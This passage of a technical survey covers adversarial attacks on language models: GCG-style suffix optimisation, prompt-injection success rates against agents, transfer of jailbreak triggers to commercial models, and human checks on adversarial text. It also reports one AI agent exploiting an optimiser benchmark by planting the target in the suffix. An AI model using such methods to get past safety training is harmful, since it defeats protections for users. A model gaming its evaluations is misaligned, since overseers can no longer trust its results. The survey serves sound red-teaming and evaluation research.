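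With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 2.5, the mean has a margin of error of about 0.7. A true advantage of 0.9 for the gradient, which would make the target word about two and a half times as probable, would still fit the data, but the test rules out a large advantage in this setting. Pandya and colleagues suspect that the loss changes too irregularly from token to token for the gradient to be a useful guide.

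Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B, a small open model acting as an agent in simulated workplaces. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out an instruction planted in the data it read. Each search optimised 30 tokens over 800 steps, with 256 candidates per step. Searches with random candidates succeeded in about 33% of attempts, compared with about 25% for gradient-chosen candidates. At least one of four searches succeeded on 67% of tasks with random candidates and on 50% with gradient-chosen ones.

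This result does not establish that random choice is better, because the gap between 67% and 50% is about seven of the 40 pairs of tasks. The search also minimised the loss on a short target sentence, while success depended on what the agent did next, so a lower loss need not have produced more successes. Pandya and colleagues also found no advantage for the gradient.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces GCG's exact gradient with one predicted from the model's internal state by a linear formula. On a standard set of test prompts, attacks using the predicted gradient succeeded 50.9% of the time against Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 49.4% for the exact gradient. The corresponding rates were 19.4% and 17.2% for Llama-2-7B, and 4.4% and 5.0% for Qwen3-4B. Searches with the predicted gradient ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast, which implies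 that computing the exact gradient took up a much larger share of the running time than it would with 512 candidates per step.

A rough gradient is therefore as good as an exact one for choosing candidates. GCG may need only approximate guidance, or it may need hardly any. Ciosek and colleagues cannot tell which, because their random baseline added random tokens without testing candidates or keeping the best.

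### Thirty-three optimisers with the same amount of computation

The evidence that the gradient helps is much stronger for harder targets. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 published optimisers on finding a 15-token suffix that makes a model write ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning that an optimiser could exploit, so the test measures only how well it lowers the loss. Each run was limited to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, which is enough for about 290,000 forward passes on a model with seven billion parameters, or somewhat more than 500 GCG steps with 512 candidates each.

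The comparison used five open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. It left out most of the components that some methods use to attack safety training, so a method that ranks low here may still be good at the task it was designed for. The table gives the mean loss over the five models. The tuned versions use settings that Optuna, an automatic tuning program, chose from 100 trials per method on Qwen-2.5-7B.

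| Optimiser | Mean loss, default settings | Mean loss, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (alters how the gradient passes back through the network) | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC (GCG with gradients averaged over recent steps) | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| TAO (GCG with a different shortlist rule) | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| Universal trigger search, 2019 | 8.23 | not given |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | not given |
| Methods without gradients | 10.5 to 15.7 | not given |

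The figures are probably averages per target token, given their size. If so, a loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.2% for each token, and a loss of 2.51 to 8%. A model that spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8, and the methods without gradients ended close to or above that.

GCG beat both its predecessors on every model. AutoPrompt did slightly better than the 2019 search on three models, but its average is worse because of the other two, both Gemma models.

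Two comparisons in the table suggest that the gradient helps. The methods without it did far worse than GCG with the same amount of computation. I-GCG and MAC, which mainly change how GCG computes its gradient, both improved on GCG, which would be surprising if the gradient were no better than random choice. But using a gradient doesn't guarantee a good result. COLD-Attack uses one and was the worst of the 33 methods, with a mean loss of 17.77 when tested without its other components.

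These results seem to conflict with the random-choice tests, so it helps to set the conditions side by side.

| Study | Model | Goal | Candidates tested per search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | Setting from tests of hardened models | One fixed word, which the input already asks for | 256,000 | No clear difference |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | An agent follows a planted instruction | 204,800 | Random 33%, gradient 25% |
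| *Claudini* | Five open models | Ten random tokens | Up to about 290,000 on a 7B model | GCG far ahead of methods without gradients |

The conflict probably comes from the different goals, since the budgets are similar. When the input already contains an instruction to print the word, the suffix only has to make the model somewhat more likely to follow it. Many different suffixes may do that, and random search can find one of them. Very few suffixes will make the model print ten unrelated tokens, and most random changes do nothing useful. Ebrahimi and colleagues' translation study showed the same contrast between untargeted and targeted attacks.

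Hofer and colleagues cite RAILS, an optimiser that doesn't use gradients, as matching gradient-based methods at getting past safety training, but its mean loss in *Claudini* was 13.01. The hardened models may also explain the conflict, since a defence can make the gradient less informative, as Cooper and colleagues' defence seems to do.

The table doesn't isolate the gradient's effect, because the methods without gradients also differ from GCG in other ways. Running GCG with random candidates on the random targets would isolate it, but that experiment is still missing.

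### Direction and distance

GCG ranks candidate tokens by HotFlip's estimate for replacing token a with token b, (e_b − e_a) · g. This estimate is the product of the distance between the two embeddings, the magnitude of the gradient g, and the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the move from e_a to e_b. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TAO-Attack* that GCG uses the gradient badly, because ranking by this product confuses direction with distance.

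Suppose the gradient has norm 1. A token at distance 3 whose direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the negative gradient has an estimated loss reduction of 1.2, while a token at distance 1 with a cosine of 0.9 has an estimated reduction of 0.9. GCG therefore ranks the distant token higher, even though the move to it is mostly perpendicular to the gradient. TAO first shortlists the tokens with the highest cosines, then samples candidates from that shortlist, giving a higher probability to those with a larger estimated reduction.

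Distance belongs in the estimate, because on an even slope a longer step in the same direction lowers the loss more. But the estimate becomes less reliable as the step gets longer, and the cosine rule doesn't limit the step's length. In the toy classifier used earlier to explain HotFlip, candidate A has a cosine of 0.89 and candidate B has a cosine of 0.71, so the cosine rule would choose A too, although B raises the loss more.

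In the comparison on random targets, TAO's rule beat GCG on all five models when both used their default settings. Tuning GCG removed this advantage, giving it the same mean loss as the untuned TAO, 3.26. Tuning made TAO slightly worse on new targets. Xu and colleagues may have found a better default, but these results don't show that ranking by the product limits what GCG can achieve. The same caution applies to any new optimiser compared only with GCG's default settings.

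### Optimisers designed by AI agents

*Claudini* also reports an attempt to automate optimiser design. The experimenters gave the code and results of the 33 methods to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model working as a coding agent. In each round the agent wrote a new optimiser, ran it on five random targets and read the results. It ran 100 experiments, moving from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress stalled. The experimenters then tested the optimisers on new targets and on two models that the agent had not used.

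The two best designs had a mean loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 16% and 8% per token. One of the two designs, version 82, builds on a published method called ADC. ADC represents each position as a mixture of tokens, adjusts the mixtures in small steps by following the gradient, and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. The agent combined two variants of ADC with the altered gradient from I-GCG, then tuned the combination over dozens of further versions.

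This design relies on the gradient much more than GCG does. A gradient step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, while a GCG step with 512 candidates takes about as much as 515, so the same compute allows about 170 times as many gradient steps. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, gradient descent had done worse than HotFlip's formula, so which works better evidently depends on the details of the method.

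The improvement was uneven across models:

| Model | GCG, default | Best tuned method | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (new to the agent) | 1.78 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B (new to the agent) | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

The agent's design far outperformed the other methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On Llama-2-7B it did worse than plain GCG, although the agent had run 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. ADC with its default settings had the best result on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27. An attacker or tester working with one model should therefore try several optimisers.

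Most of the progress came from recombining published ideas. When the agent started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on the development targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with the whole library. GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 and 1.06 in the same two conditions.

GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut, which was to start the search with the ten-token target already in the 15-token suffix. The mean loss on new Qwen targets fell to 0.04. The experimenters excluded this version because it exploits the test rather than improving the optimiser. However, it shows that suffixes with very low loss exist, so the published methods' much higher losses come from failing to find them.

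### Searching for readable text

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish that mixes scripts, punctuation and pieces of words, and a filter that measures perplexity can catch them. The simplest remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

λ × (average negative log-probability of the prompt's tokens)

The average is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity, and λ is its weight. With λ = 1, raising the perplexity from 100 to 1,000 adds 2.3 to the penalty. That is far more than in Arockiaraj and colleagues' trigger search, which penalised perplexity itself.

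Cardoso and colleagues tested penalties with λ between 0.3 and 9 on 50 mostly difficult features of Gemma 2 2B. Larger penalties gave lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty did not help the search avoid dead ends. Three raters also judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. A penalty with λ = 1 made no significant difference to their ratings. Prompts with very high activations tended to make this clear even without a penalty.

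Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) keeps several prompts at once, each with a different λ, so one run produces prompts ranging from fluent text with weak activation to garbled text with strong activation. In the same study, GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63% of 486 features. The comparison favoured GCG, because it ran six independent searches and kept the best, while EPO used part of its search on fluent variants. A later extension of EPO freezes the tokens that activate the feature most and rewrites the rest with a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps using the text on both sides.

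BEAST searches only likely text and needs no gradient. It builds a prompt from left to right, drawing each new token from the model's predictions and keeping the best partial prompts in a beam. On the features it was nearly as good as GCG, with a higher activation than GCG on 44% of them. On *Claudini*'s random targets its mean loss was 13.58, compared with 4.43 for GCG. Even a readable solution to these, such as a request to repeat the ten target tokens, would contain tokens that BEAST would almost never draw.

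Cardoso and colleagues combined the two approaches in ADAPT, which starts with a beam search like BEAST's and then alternates between changes proposed by the gradient and changes proposed by the model. It raises the fluency penalty gradually, so the penalty hardly affects the early search. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the features and than BEAST on 84%. The raters also found its prompts clearer. The gradient and the model's predictions seem to find different useful tokens, which fits the earlier finding that the gradient undervalues some tokens the model proposes.

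### Whether suffixes transfer between models

An attacker who wants to use gradients against a commercial model depends on transfer from open models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on several open chat models and reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 2.1% on Claude.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer more widely, on 13 open models. They optimised three triggers for each combination of source models. They then measured how much each trigger raised the share of unsafe requests that a model answered harmfully, as judged by another model, Llama-Guard. They measured the increase rather than the total share, which matters because some models answer such requests harmfully even without a trigger, as Vicuna-7B did for 8% of the requests in one test set.

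Transfer between models was inconsistent. Triggers from the combinations that Zou and colleagues had used worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but on average had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B. Triggers did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

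The type of safety training strongly affected how well a model resisted triggers. Six of the models were trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. These models resisted triggers from other models, and often resisted triggers optimised directly on them. Triggers optimised on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. GCG needed fewer steps, and its triggers worked more often and also worked on requests that the search had not used.

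Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 on the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat. Without a trigger, the resulting model was almost as safe as Llama2-7B-Chat: it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests on average, while Llama2-7B-Chat gave none. But it lacked Llama2-7B-Chat's resistance to triggers, a difference that an ordinary safety test would not have revealed.

This doesn't prove that preference optimisation itself is the cause. Llama2-7B-Chat also had much more safety training of other kinds than the imitations did. A fair test would train the same base model on the same amount of safety data with each method. The searches used only GCG and were limited to 24 hours, and some had not converged by then. Later optimisers might do better, and Meade and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming transferable triggers don't exist.

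The revised version of the study has a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Its abstract now describes triggers as "not consistently transferable" instead of "not universal", and transfer as "poor and inconsistent" instead of just inconsistent. It still includes the 13 models and the contrast between types of safety training. The new wording fits the evidence better because some triggers did transfer.

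*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, by contrast, starts from the observation that suffixes often transfer, and identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with successful transfer. One is a property of the prompt without the suffix, so studies that use different prompts can report different transfer rates for the same suffix.

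Hofer and colleagues measured transfer to more recent models. They took cases in which a token sequence optimised on Qwen3-4B had worked on that model, and tried the same sequence on seven others. "Universal" sequences were optimised over many tasks at once.

| Target model | Optimised for one task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
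| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The sequences kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model with almost 60 times as many parameters. They nearly always failed on models outside the family, even though the cases were selected because they had worked on the source model, which should have favoured transfer. The universal sequences transferred better than the others to every model whose results were reported separately, probably because they depended less on the details of one task.

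All these models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them at the frontier. The FlipJev attack on a commercial model from 2026 avoided the transfer problem by querying the model directly. But it needed the probabilities of a few fixed answers, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

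## Checking that the altered text keeps its meaning and label

An attack that aims for one fixed string is easier to judge than an attack on a classifier, because the model either outputs the string or doesn't. When an attack changes a classifier's prediction, the new prediction may be correct because the edit also changed the correct label, as happened when MHA changed "mouth" to "car" in an SNLI hypothesis. Until someone has checked the altered texts, the success rate is a poor measure of how often the model was wrong.

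### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues group the rules that attacks try to follow into four kinds of constraint. The table shows how changes to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" can break each kind.

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammar | The change adds no errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
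| Overlap | Few characters differ | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

TextFooler breaks several of these. It turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", and "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction".

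An altered text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its correct label, but not always. If a classifier has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the label. More often, the meaning changes and the label stays the same. An altered film review, for example, can praise a different aspect of the film and still be positive. A tester therefore needs to check both the meaning and the label.

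The usual automatic test of meaning turns both texts into vectors with a sentence encoder and requires a minimum cosine similarity. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), whose scores correlate at 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark. Morris and colleagues show human judges the two texts side by side with the differences highlighted. The judges rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." Morris and colleagues propose a minimum average of 4, which stands for "agree". The wording matters because people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings when most of the words match, even if one changed word alters the meaning.

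A program such as LanguageTool, an open-source proofreader with thousands of rules, can count the grammatical errors in both versions, since the original may contain errors too. Judges should also see both versions and say whether the changes introduced errors. A program alone can measure overlap by counting the characters or words that differ.

To test whether altered texts look suspicious, judges read a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, one at a time, and label each one real or computer-altered. If half the texts are altered and the judges can't tell the difference, they will be right about 50% of the time. A classifier trained to do the same task could replace the judges.

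### How two attacks scored

Morris and colleagues applied these tests to TextFooler and to the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten judgements on each. TextFooler averaged 3.28 for meaning and the genetic attack 2.70, so judges were on average unsure whether TextFooler's texts kept their meaning and leaned towards "no" for the genetic attack's. The attacks had different victim models, so the gap between their scores is less reliable than the finding that both fell below 4. Judges also disagreed a good deal, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common rating on average.

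LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were mistakes that people rarely make. Wrong verb forms after words like "can't", as in "i can't compares", appeared 25 times in the originals and 328 times in the altered texts.

To test whether people could spot altered text, the researchers used only short film reviews from MR, some of them altered by TextFooler. Judges were right 69.2% of the time. They took 43% of the altered reviews for genuine and flagged 19% of the originals as altered.

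### Tightening the constraints

The same researchers then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its constraints. To set the thresholds, they asked people whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They also generated texts with minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99, measured with a BERT-based encoder, and judges on average agreed that meaning was preserved at 0.98. TFAdjusted also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

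The table gives the results against BERT. The last three rows come from an ablation that removed one constraint at a time.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning score, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning score, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| TFAdjusted without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
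| TFAdjusted without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded about as often as the original TextFooler, even though every text still had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98. The grammar check made hardly any difference. Judges spotted TFAdjusted's texts with 58.8% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler's.

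Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that really preserve meaning and grammar. Some of the examples that pass strict checks are still convincing errors. In a review that advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, changing "film" to "films" changed BERT's prediction. But a strict threshold can also reject good substitutes, so the low success rates may be partly due to how few edits the attack could try.

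Higher-quality adversarial examples were not more useful as training data in this study. From the 9,595 training reviews in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. The researchers added each set to the original data and trained five BERT models on each version. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on clean text and TFAdjusted's slightly raised it, but neither set significantly changed the models' robustness to the two attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported that training on TextFooler's examples improved robustness. Robustness varied so much between training runs that a single run could have shown a gain by chance.

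A later experiment did find a gain. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained DistilBERT for one epoch (one pass through the data) on clean reviews and four on adversarial examples from TextFooler. Accuracy under TextFooler's attack rose from 5.5% to 17.7% on MR, and from 11.6% to 43.2% on a set of offensive tweets. Their training program generated new examples in every epoch, whereas Morris and colleagues generated theirs once, by attacking a finished model. That probably explains much of the difference, since Ivgi and Berant found that new examples protect a model far better than a fixed set.

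### Synonyms that don't fit the sentence

A thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so an attack that ignores the sense will often pick the wrong ones. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and the only WordNet synonym for that sense is "commend". WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate" for another sense, but substituting "urge" produces "I highly urge it", which is unnatural in a film review.

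Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, sorted 26,600 substitutions that PWWS had made in AG News items. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% matched a different sense of that word. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, which usually break the grammar.

Embeddings and masked language models did worse by this standard. For each word that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee generated 30 candidates with each method and counted how many were WordNet synonyms.

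| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Other forms of the word | Antonyms | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

These counts probably overstate the problem. A program chose the sense of each word, and it can choose wrongly. WordNet's senses are often so close that a synonym of one would also fit another, and a word can suit a sentence without being listed as a synonym. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that nobody rated the words in the last column, although the examples they print are mostly unrelated to the original words. The candidates were also counted before the constraints were applied, and the constraints are supposed to remove the bad ones.

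### What the automatic checks miss

The constraints remove some kinds of bad substitute much better than others. Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Word similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms, as counter-fitting is designed to ensure, but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, because "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than any true synonym is. Raising the threshold is therefore more likely to remove real synonyms than changes such as "film" to "films". This helps explain the kind of example TFAdjusted finds and makes its low success rate weaker evidence of robustness.

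Sentence encoders have a different weakness. They give similar vectors to texts that share most of their words, whatever the remaining words mean. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, USE's similarity scores were about as high as with synonyms. When they replaced up to ten words with random common words, the average similarity was still roughly 0.80 or more. Many attacks accept any text that scores above 0.85 or an even lower threshold.

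LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to a wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of only 0.97 errors. The reported rate of new grammatical errors in TFAdjusted's texts is 0%, but this was guaranteed because LanguageTool both filtered the texts and measured the rate.

A search makes such weaknesses worse because it tries many candidates. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 candidates are valid, and a check accepts 90% of the valid ones and 5% of the others. It will pass 36 valid candidates and 48 invalid ones, so most of those it passes are invalid even though it is right about 95% of the time. The search then selects candidates that change the prediction, and words that change the meaning are more likely to change the prediction. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020)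 proposes testing a constraint by attacking it directly, for example by looking for antonym swaps that leave the sentence vector almost unchanged.

### How much survives human review

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvGLUE, a set of adversarial texts that people have checked. The team attacked models on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and filtered the results of the automatic attacks. Each text had to fool all three of the models used to make the attacks. Attacks that changed words could alter no more than 15% of a text's words. Five crowd workers, who had each scored at least 85% on 20 ordinary examples, then labelled each remaining text, and at least four of them had to choose the original label.

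The paper's summary says that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but the detailed figures don't support this. The table shows the results for the film-review examples from TextFooler and TextBugger, which was used here to introduce typos.

| Outcome | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three models | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Changed more than 15% of words | 11.1% | 22.4% |
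| Fewer than four annotators agreed | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Annotators agreed on another label | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Kept | 9.4% | 10.0% |

Most of the rejected texts never reached an annotator, and a text's failure to fool a second model doesn't show whether it kept its meaning. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) nevertheless repeats the misreading, citing the 90% figure when introducing its own checks.

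Annotators rejected 63% of the TextFooler texts they saw and 22% of the TextBugger texts. The TextBugger rate fits HotFlip's test, in which people read the altered news items almost as accurately as the clean ones. Across five word-level attacks, the average rejection rate was between 53% and 71%, depending on the task. These rates may not apply to all the attacks' output, because the texts shown to annotators had to fool three models. An edit that changes the correct answer should make all accurate models change their predictions, so this requirement may let through a disproportionate number of invalid texts.

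In the largest study of how people read such texts, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. Earlier evaluations were much smaller, with two people in the paper that introduced TextFooler and six in the one that introduced PWWS. In the 2023 study, each participant first saw altered and unaltered texts one at a time, never both versions of the same text, and saw pairs only later. The table gives five of the nine attacks.

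| Text | Given the original label | Suspected of being altered | Meaning kept, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE (words proposed by BERT) | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

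According to the paper, people would put 28% of the adversarial texts in a different class. But they also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the 28%.

An attack can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another. TextFooler's texts nearly always kept their label, but people often noticed the alteration and doubted that the meaning was the same. BAE's texts were among the least suspicious, so a test of fluency alone would have favoured BAE, although it was one of the worst attacks at keeping the label. People labelled its texts correctly little more often than chance, probably because the words BERT proposes fit the sentence but can reverse the opinion.

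LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who saw both versions reported new errors in 40.6%. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore advise against using a grammar checker in place of people, which Morris and colleagues had preferred. Their survey covered only sentiment in English texts of up to 50 words. It also sampled lightly and heavily altered texts equally, so it probably included a larger share of heavily altered texts than the attacks usually produce. This affects the suspicion results, because suspicion rose with the number of changes. The share of texts that kept their label did not depend on the number of changes.

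### Language models as judges

Human review is slow and expensive, so recent studies often use a language model to judge whether an altered text keeps its meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared one such judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with two people on 150 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, but the two people often differed on whether the meaning was the same.

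Agreement this good on one set of texts may not carry over to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined language models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. These judges usually agree well with people on standard test sets, but on the outputs of adversarial attacks they did only slightly better than chance on average and overstated the attacks' success. The paper tested judgments of harm rather than meaning, but a judge of meaning also has to work on unusual text that an attack has selected.

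*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models used as judges often confuse the qualities they rate, such as fluency and relevance, and that superficial changes can sway them. A tester should therefore ask about label, meaning and grammar in separate prompts. Using the victim model as the judge is especially risky, because an edit that misleads it once may mislead it again.

The Alternative Annotator Test is a more formal check. It leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person did, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) used the test for an unrelated task, with three people labelling 50 items for each of two judges. Both judges passed, one succeeding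 against two of the three people and the other against all three. A test of this size is affordable for most studies of adversarial text.

### Whether readers must not notice

Some researchers doubt that adversarial text needs to look natural. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that most work mixes up several purposes, including security, evaluation and making training data. They say work on security should use security tasks and start from what real attackers want. They released a collection of such tasks, Advbench, and found that simple hand-written rules had more practical value than existing methods.

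*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) makes a similar case against synonym attacks. Searching for synonyms requires access to the model, which a spammer or someone posting on social media is unlikely to have. Such a person can instead drop letters or run words together, as in "Adversarial attacksare harmless", as long as readers can still work out the message. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind.

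Dyrmishi and colleagues argue for natural wording, using examples such as phishing and fake news. A phishing email that gets past the filter still fails if its odd vocabulary alerts the reader. But they say that the right criteria depend on the threat, and that their results don't mean any attack is simply "worse than claimed".

Both sides agree that the altered text must keep its message, since an insult that nobody can recognise as one does no harm. They disagree about whether it must also be grammatical and avoid raising suspicion. That depends on what the reader wants and whether a person checks the text.

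| Situation | What the altered text must keep | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or abuse sent past an automatic filter | A message readers can work out | Grammar, natural wording |
| Phishing or fake news | The message and natural wording | Closeness to the original text |
| A plagiarised essay | Meaning and correct grammar | Closeness to the original text |
| A developer's test of a classifier | The correct label | Natural wording, unless real inputs have it |

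An attacker who doesn't mind readers noticing the edits may still have to get past software that detects or corrects them. In the 2022 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool's spelling correction removed 87.4% of the successful examples from DeepWordBug, which changes characters, but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. The study classes TextFooler's examples as realistic and DeepWordBug's as unrealistic, and found that training on DeepWordBug's examples gave less protection against TextFooler than training on word substitutions did. This doesn't show that realistic examples are better for training in general, because the model trained on word substitutions was also tested on word substitutions, and that match could explain the difference.

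Security benchmarks have not settled how to check that altered text keeps its meaning and label. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses Advbench to attack detectors of spam, toxicity and disinformation, and still measures the quality of its texts by USE similarity, perplexity and new grammatical errors.

### A checking procedure

A judge needs to assess the altered text before seeing the original, because afterwards the judge can no longer say how the altered text would read on its own.

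1. Before the attack, write down who would use it, who would read the text, and which constraints follow. Define the correct label precisely enough for a stranger to apply it.
2. Test the automatic checks on known cases, including antonyms, synonyms in the wrong sense and broken verbs. Set the thresholds from human ratings of a small sample.
3. Run the attack with these checks, then read some of the output. A pattern such as repeated negations or insults will often be obvious after 20 examples.
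4. Draw a random sample of the successes, mix it with unaltered texts, and have about five people label each text without seeing the other version. Following AdvGLUE, accept an altered text if at least four choose the original label. The unaltered texts show how often people reject texts that nobody has changed.
5. If the threat requires natural text, ask the same people whether each text seems computer-altered.
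6. Only then show the pairs, and ask separately whether the changes preserve the meaning and whether they introduce errors. For a benchmark, a stricter rule may be worth the loss of examples. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* describes keeping a text only if every annotator rates it 4 or 5 out of 5.
7. Use a language model for the remaining texts only if it agrees with people on this sample, checked separately for each attack.
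8. Report the success rate before and after review, and how many texts each filter removed.

For example, suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of inputs and people accept 60 of a sample of 100 successes. The reviewed success rate is 48%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 56%. The 48% figure is also a low estimate of what an attacker could achieve, because the search stopped at its first success on each input and might have found a valid alteration had it continued.

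## What attack results say about a model's robustness

One altered text that fools a model and that human judges accept is enough to prove that the model has a weakness. A failed search doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a different search or a larger budget might find such a text.

A model's robust accuracy is the share of texts for which it classifies the original and every altered version in the search space correctly. After-attack accuracy also includes texts with an altered version that the model misclassifies but the search missed. It is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and running a second attack on the surviving texts can lower this figure but not raise it.

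### Calculating a success rate

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack alters 720 of those 900 so that the classifier gets them wrong. Judges read the 720 altered texts and agree that the original label is still correct for 504 of them (70%).

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
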